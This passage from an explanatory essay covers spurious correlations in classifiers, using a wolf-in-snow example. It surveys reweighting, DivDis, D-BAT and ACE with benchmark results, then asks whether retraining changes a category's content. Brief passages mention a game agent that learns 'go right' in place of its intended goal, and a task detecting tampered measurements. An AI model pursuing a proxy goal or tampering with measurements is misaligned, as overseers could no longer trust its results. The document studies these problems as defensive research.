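where p is the probability that the original network gave to the correct label, and γ is a number that the engineers choose. For the snow detector, p is 0.9 for a wolf in snow and 0.1 for a wolf on grass. With γ at about 3.7, one wolf on grass then counts as much as 19 wolves in snow, which exactly balances data set B. The pictures have to be new to the network for this to work. If it had memorised the exceptions, p would be high for them too, and they would get no extra weight.

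When researchers choose pictures for training a whole network, both the balance of groups and the choice of pictures within each group matter. *Mind the Tail* (2026) selects small training sets that cover many visual concepts. On Waterbirds, a random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3 percent. A selection with the same mix of groups as the concept-based one, including 18.8 percent conflict cases, gave 63.7 percent, which was still lower than the concept-based selection. With that mix held fixed, choosing the most difficult pictures gave only 52.2 percent, while choosing easy ones gave 64.0 percent. So when the engineers add pictures of wolves on grass, they should not choose the most difficult ones, such as the blurriest photographs.

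None of these studies gives a minimum number of conflict cases that holds for every network. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports that editing a ResNet-34 with only ten cleaned pictures substantially reduced its reliance on the Waterbirds backgrounds. Results with so few examples depend on what the network has already learned. Hill and colleagues point out that last-layer retraining works only if ordinary training has produced features for both the target and the confound, and the only fault is that the last layer relies too much on the confound. If the earlier layers of the wolf network contain no information about muzzles or fur, reweighting the last layer cannot make it recognise a wolf.

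### Diversify and Disambiguate

The pasture camera may have taken thousands of photographs that nobody has had time to label. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose a method, DivDis, that uses such pictures to build several candidate classifiers and leaves the choice between them to a person. For the wolves it would work like this:

1. The engineers build a network with two output layers, called heads, which share all the earlier layers.
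2. They train both heads on data set A with the usual loss, so each must sort wolves in snow from dogs on grass.
3. During the same training, they feed in the unlabelled photographs and penalise the heads for giving related answers.
4. They find the unlabelled photographs on which the heads disagree most and ask a person to label a few of them.
5. They keep the head that gets more of these right.

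The training program minimises

Σ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ R(fᵢ)

Here L is the ordinary loss of head fᵢ on the labelled photographs. I is the mutual information between the answers of two different heads on the unlabelled ones. R measures how far a head's share of "wolf" answers is from the share the engineers expect, and penalizing this difference stops a head from giving every new picture the same label. The two λs set the strength of the penalties.

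Simply rewarding disagreement would be a mistake, because a head could then rely on the snow and reverse its answer on every unlabelled picture. Lee and colleagues use mutual information because it is as high for two heads that always disagree as for two that always agree. Suppose there are 100 unlabelled photographs of each combination of animal and ground. The four rules that fit data set A then give these values:

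| Pair of heads | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| "Wolf" and "wolf" | 1 bit |
| "Wolf" and "wolf and snow" | 0.31 bits |
| "Wolf and snow" and "wolf or snow" | 0.12 bits |
| "Wolf" and "snow" | 0 bits |

Only the last pair incurs no penalty, so the method favours the two simple properties over their compounds, even without a definition of a wolf.

Lee and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds after removing all 240 conflict cases from the training set. The unlabelled pictures came from the original validation set, which includes all four groups. Worst-group accuracy was 82.4 percent for DivDis, 47.1 for Group DRO and 7.0 for ordinary training. Choosing the better of two independently trained networks gave 36.0 percent, presumably because both had learned the background. Most of DivDis's improvement over ordinary training therefore came from the penalty on related answers.

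The person had to label only a few pictures. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels by default, and one was enough in a simpler task with digits and vehicles. On the fully confounded data, DivDis with four labels did better than last-layer retraining or ordinary training with 128 labelled pictures. That comparison favours DivDis somewhat, because it also learned from the unlabelled pictures. But choosing between two trained classifiers takes less information than training one. When two heads disagree about whether a photograph shows a "wolf" or a "dog", exactly one is right. If the intended head is right about 80 percent of such photographs, one label identifies it 80 percent of the time, five labels 94 percent and fifteen labels 99.6 percent.

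### Where the method did poorly

On the standard version of CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the confound is gender, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 55.0 percent. A method that trains a second time on its own mistakes reached 81.1 percent with group labels to tune its settings, but only 40.6 percent without them.

DivDis also worked less well with more than two candidates. Lee and colleagues made collages of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label perfectly. With four heads, the best head for the handwritten digit was right 99.4 percent of the time. For the hardest picture, a photograph of an object, the best head was right 53.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 68.7 percent for a network trained directly on that picture. With two heads, three of the four results were worse, some only slightly, including the digit's, which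 fell to 98.1 percent. Engineers who don't know how many confounds their data contain won't know how many heads to use.

In a medical test, Lee and colleagues used X-rays of collapsed lungs, where the confound was chest drains, a common treatment. For patients without a drain, the AUC rose only from 0.717 to 0.737. To get even this small gain, they chose the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which required knowing about the drains beforehand.

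In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) independently tested DivDis and a similar method, D-BAT, which trains a second network to disagree with the first on every unlabelled picture. D-BAT worked best when all of those pictures were conflict cases, while DivDis worked best when half of them were. Each method lost up to 30 points of accuracy on other mixtures. Accuracy also depended on the choice of pretrained network. On fully confounded Waterbirds, DivDis with the second-best network had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4 percent, and increasing the number of heads from two to five gave 48.4 percent.

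Benoit and colleagues also prove that disagreement alone guarantees very little. For any set of unlabelled pictures, there can be almost twice as many heads as pictures, with every pair disagreeing on at least half the pictures and no head doing better than chance. The method works in practice because networks tend to learn certain features. It fails when the intended target isn't one of them, because there is then no correct head for a person to choose. The engineers should therefore check how many of the labelled photographs the winning head gets right, since a head that wins by nine to seven is probably not a wolf detector.

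### Extending a concept beyond its examples

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem more generally. It defines concept extrapolation as taking a concept, feature or goal defined in one context and extending it safely to a more general one. This is needed when properties that used to occur together no longer do, as when the wolves appear on grass.

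*CoinRun* (2023) applies the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) to a platform game in which the coin is always at the far right during training, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. Standard agents learn to go right and ignore the coin when it is somewhere else. The paper describes generalising in one test environment as "a good start" and predicts that ACE will extend to many similar problems, but this prediction is more a hope than a finding.

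Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, compare a classifier version of ACE with DivDis and D-BAT. ACE also trains several heads on the same labels. Engineers specify the minimum share of unlabelled pictures that they expect to be conflict cases. At each step, ACE selects that share of the pictures, choosing those on which the heads are closest to disagreeing, and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those pictures only.

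The pasture shows why the minimum matters. Of its 1,000 photographs, 220 are conflict cases. With a minimum of 10 percent, ACE has to find 100 disagreements, which is possible for a wolf head and a snow head. With a minimum of 50 percent, it has to find 500, so those two heads would have to disagree on at least 280 photographs where they ought to agree. DivDis would have less trouble with the pasture than its preference for an even mixture suggests, because its penalty actually requires the two properties to be independent, as Daniels and colleagues show. Wolves are in 10 percent of the pictures and snow is in 20 percent, so independence would produce 26 percent conflict cases, close to the actual 22 percent.

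In experiments on six fully confounded collections, ACE with a minimum of 50 percent did best when at least half of the unlabelled pictures were conflict cases, and poorly when fewer were. With a minimum of 10 percent it did best at that level and worse as the share rose. Daniels and colleagues also used the standard Waterbirds training set, with these results in percent:

| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
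|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, minimum 50% | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

ACE's lead over DivDis in the worst group is within the variation between runs, but the difference in the background column is larger. With ACE, one head had become a good detector of birds and the other of backgrounds, so a person would have had two recognisable candidates to choose from. The method's developers, who have a patent pending, produced these results and used labelled test data to match heads to properties. DivDis scored at least 81.0 percent in the worst group in Lee and colleagues' own tests, so the ranking may depend on settings. Daniels and colleagues also warn that heads can satisfy the method by disagreeing over some unrelated feature.

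Sometimes the structure of a problem can show which head is the intended one, so a person doesn't have to choose. In one test of ACE, a network must judge whether an outcome is really good or whether someone has tampered with the measurements to make it look good. Nobody tampers when the outcome is already good, so whenever the two heads disagree, the intended one should be the head that answers "no". ACE came within one percentage point of the best method on one of two such tasks and ranked second on the other, although it treated the suspect data as unlabelled.

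### What a person's choice settles

When an engineer labels a picture of a dog in snow "dog", the label rules out the snow head, which no label in data set A could do. But such labels can only rule out candidates that some head represents, and only on pictures where the heads differ. If both heads accept a life-size model of a wolf standing in snow, the engineer won't be asked to label it, so preferring the wolf head doesn't settle whether models should count as wolves.

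The engineers may also find that they had no settled intention. Suppose one head accepts wolf-dog hybrids, the other rejects them, and the program requests labels for 16 photographs of hybrids. If nobody had considered hybrids before, the labels can't reflect an earlier decision. Two engineers might split the photographs eight to eight, and neither head would win. If one engineer labels all 16 the same way on a whim, one head wins, but the result reflects a decision made that afternoon, and it would be wrong to describe it later as what the engineers had meant all along.

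The engineers have to decide whether a hybrid counts as a wolf, because more labels won't settle it. The classifier's purpose may guide them. A farmer will want an alarm for a hybrid that kills sheep, while a biologist counting a protected species may want to exclude it. Until they decide, the engineers should leave hybrids out of the labels used to choose the head. Otherwise the choice between a wolf detector and a snow detector could depend on someone's opinion about hybrids.

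They can also keep both heads and sound the alarm when either one outputs "wolf". On the pasture, with perfect wolf and snow heads, this would produce 260 alarms a year and miss no wolves, compared with 200 alarms and 60 missed wolves for the snow detector alone. The farmer might accept the extra alarms for a season while the engineers decide between the heads. The alarm would also sound for hybrids if either head classifies them as wolves.

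### Does retraining reveal the old content or replace it?

Suppose the engineers retrain only the last layer on balanced photographs, and the new "wolf" output recognises wolves on any ground. This shows that the earlier layers encoded information about the animal. It doesn't show that the network's original category referred to wolves, because the old output may never have used that information.

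The ski resort could retrain the last layer of the same network with labels for snow, and that would probably work at least as well. Successful retraining therefore can't reveal what the old category referred to, since the farm's result would indicate wolves and the resort's would indicate snow. Similarly, in Lee and colleagues' learning curves for a simple artificial task, both heads first learned much the same rule as an ordinary classifier and only later diverged towards different features. Choosing one head afterwards can't show that their shared early state was already about the property that head ended up detecting.

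The accounts of content disagree about what retraining does to the category. If content depends on which causes training selected the category to respond to, retraining replaces the old category, which probably represented snow or brightness, with one that represents wolves or the look of wolves. On the strict indication account, the old category's content was unsettled, and retraining settles the content only of the new category. If content depends on what the people who wrote the labels intended, or on how the farmer uses the alarm, the category represented wolves both before and after retraining, which only made the classifier better at detecting them.

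Buckner's theory comes closest to supporting the idea that later learning reveals earlier content. A child who learns to tell tigers from cats shows what her earlier category was about, because she was already likely to correct it in that direction. The wolf network had no such tendency of its own, since the direction of its later training depended on who supplied the labels. If there is no further fact about content, then saying that later training revealed the network's earlier content and saying that it replaced that content are two ways of describing the same change in the weights.

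We think last-layer retraining is better described as replacing the internal category. The engineers discard the old output weights and train new ones from scratch, so the new category keeps the old one's name and position but not its rule for sorting pictures. If they instead adjust all the weights gradually, there may be no definite moment at which one category replaces the other. In either case, they should keep a copy of the old network, because they can find out what triggered last winter's alarms only by examining the old weights. They may also need a copy of the new weights, since further training on confounded photographs can undo the correction.
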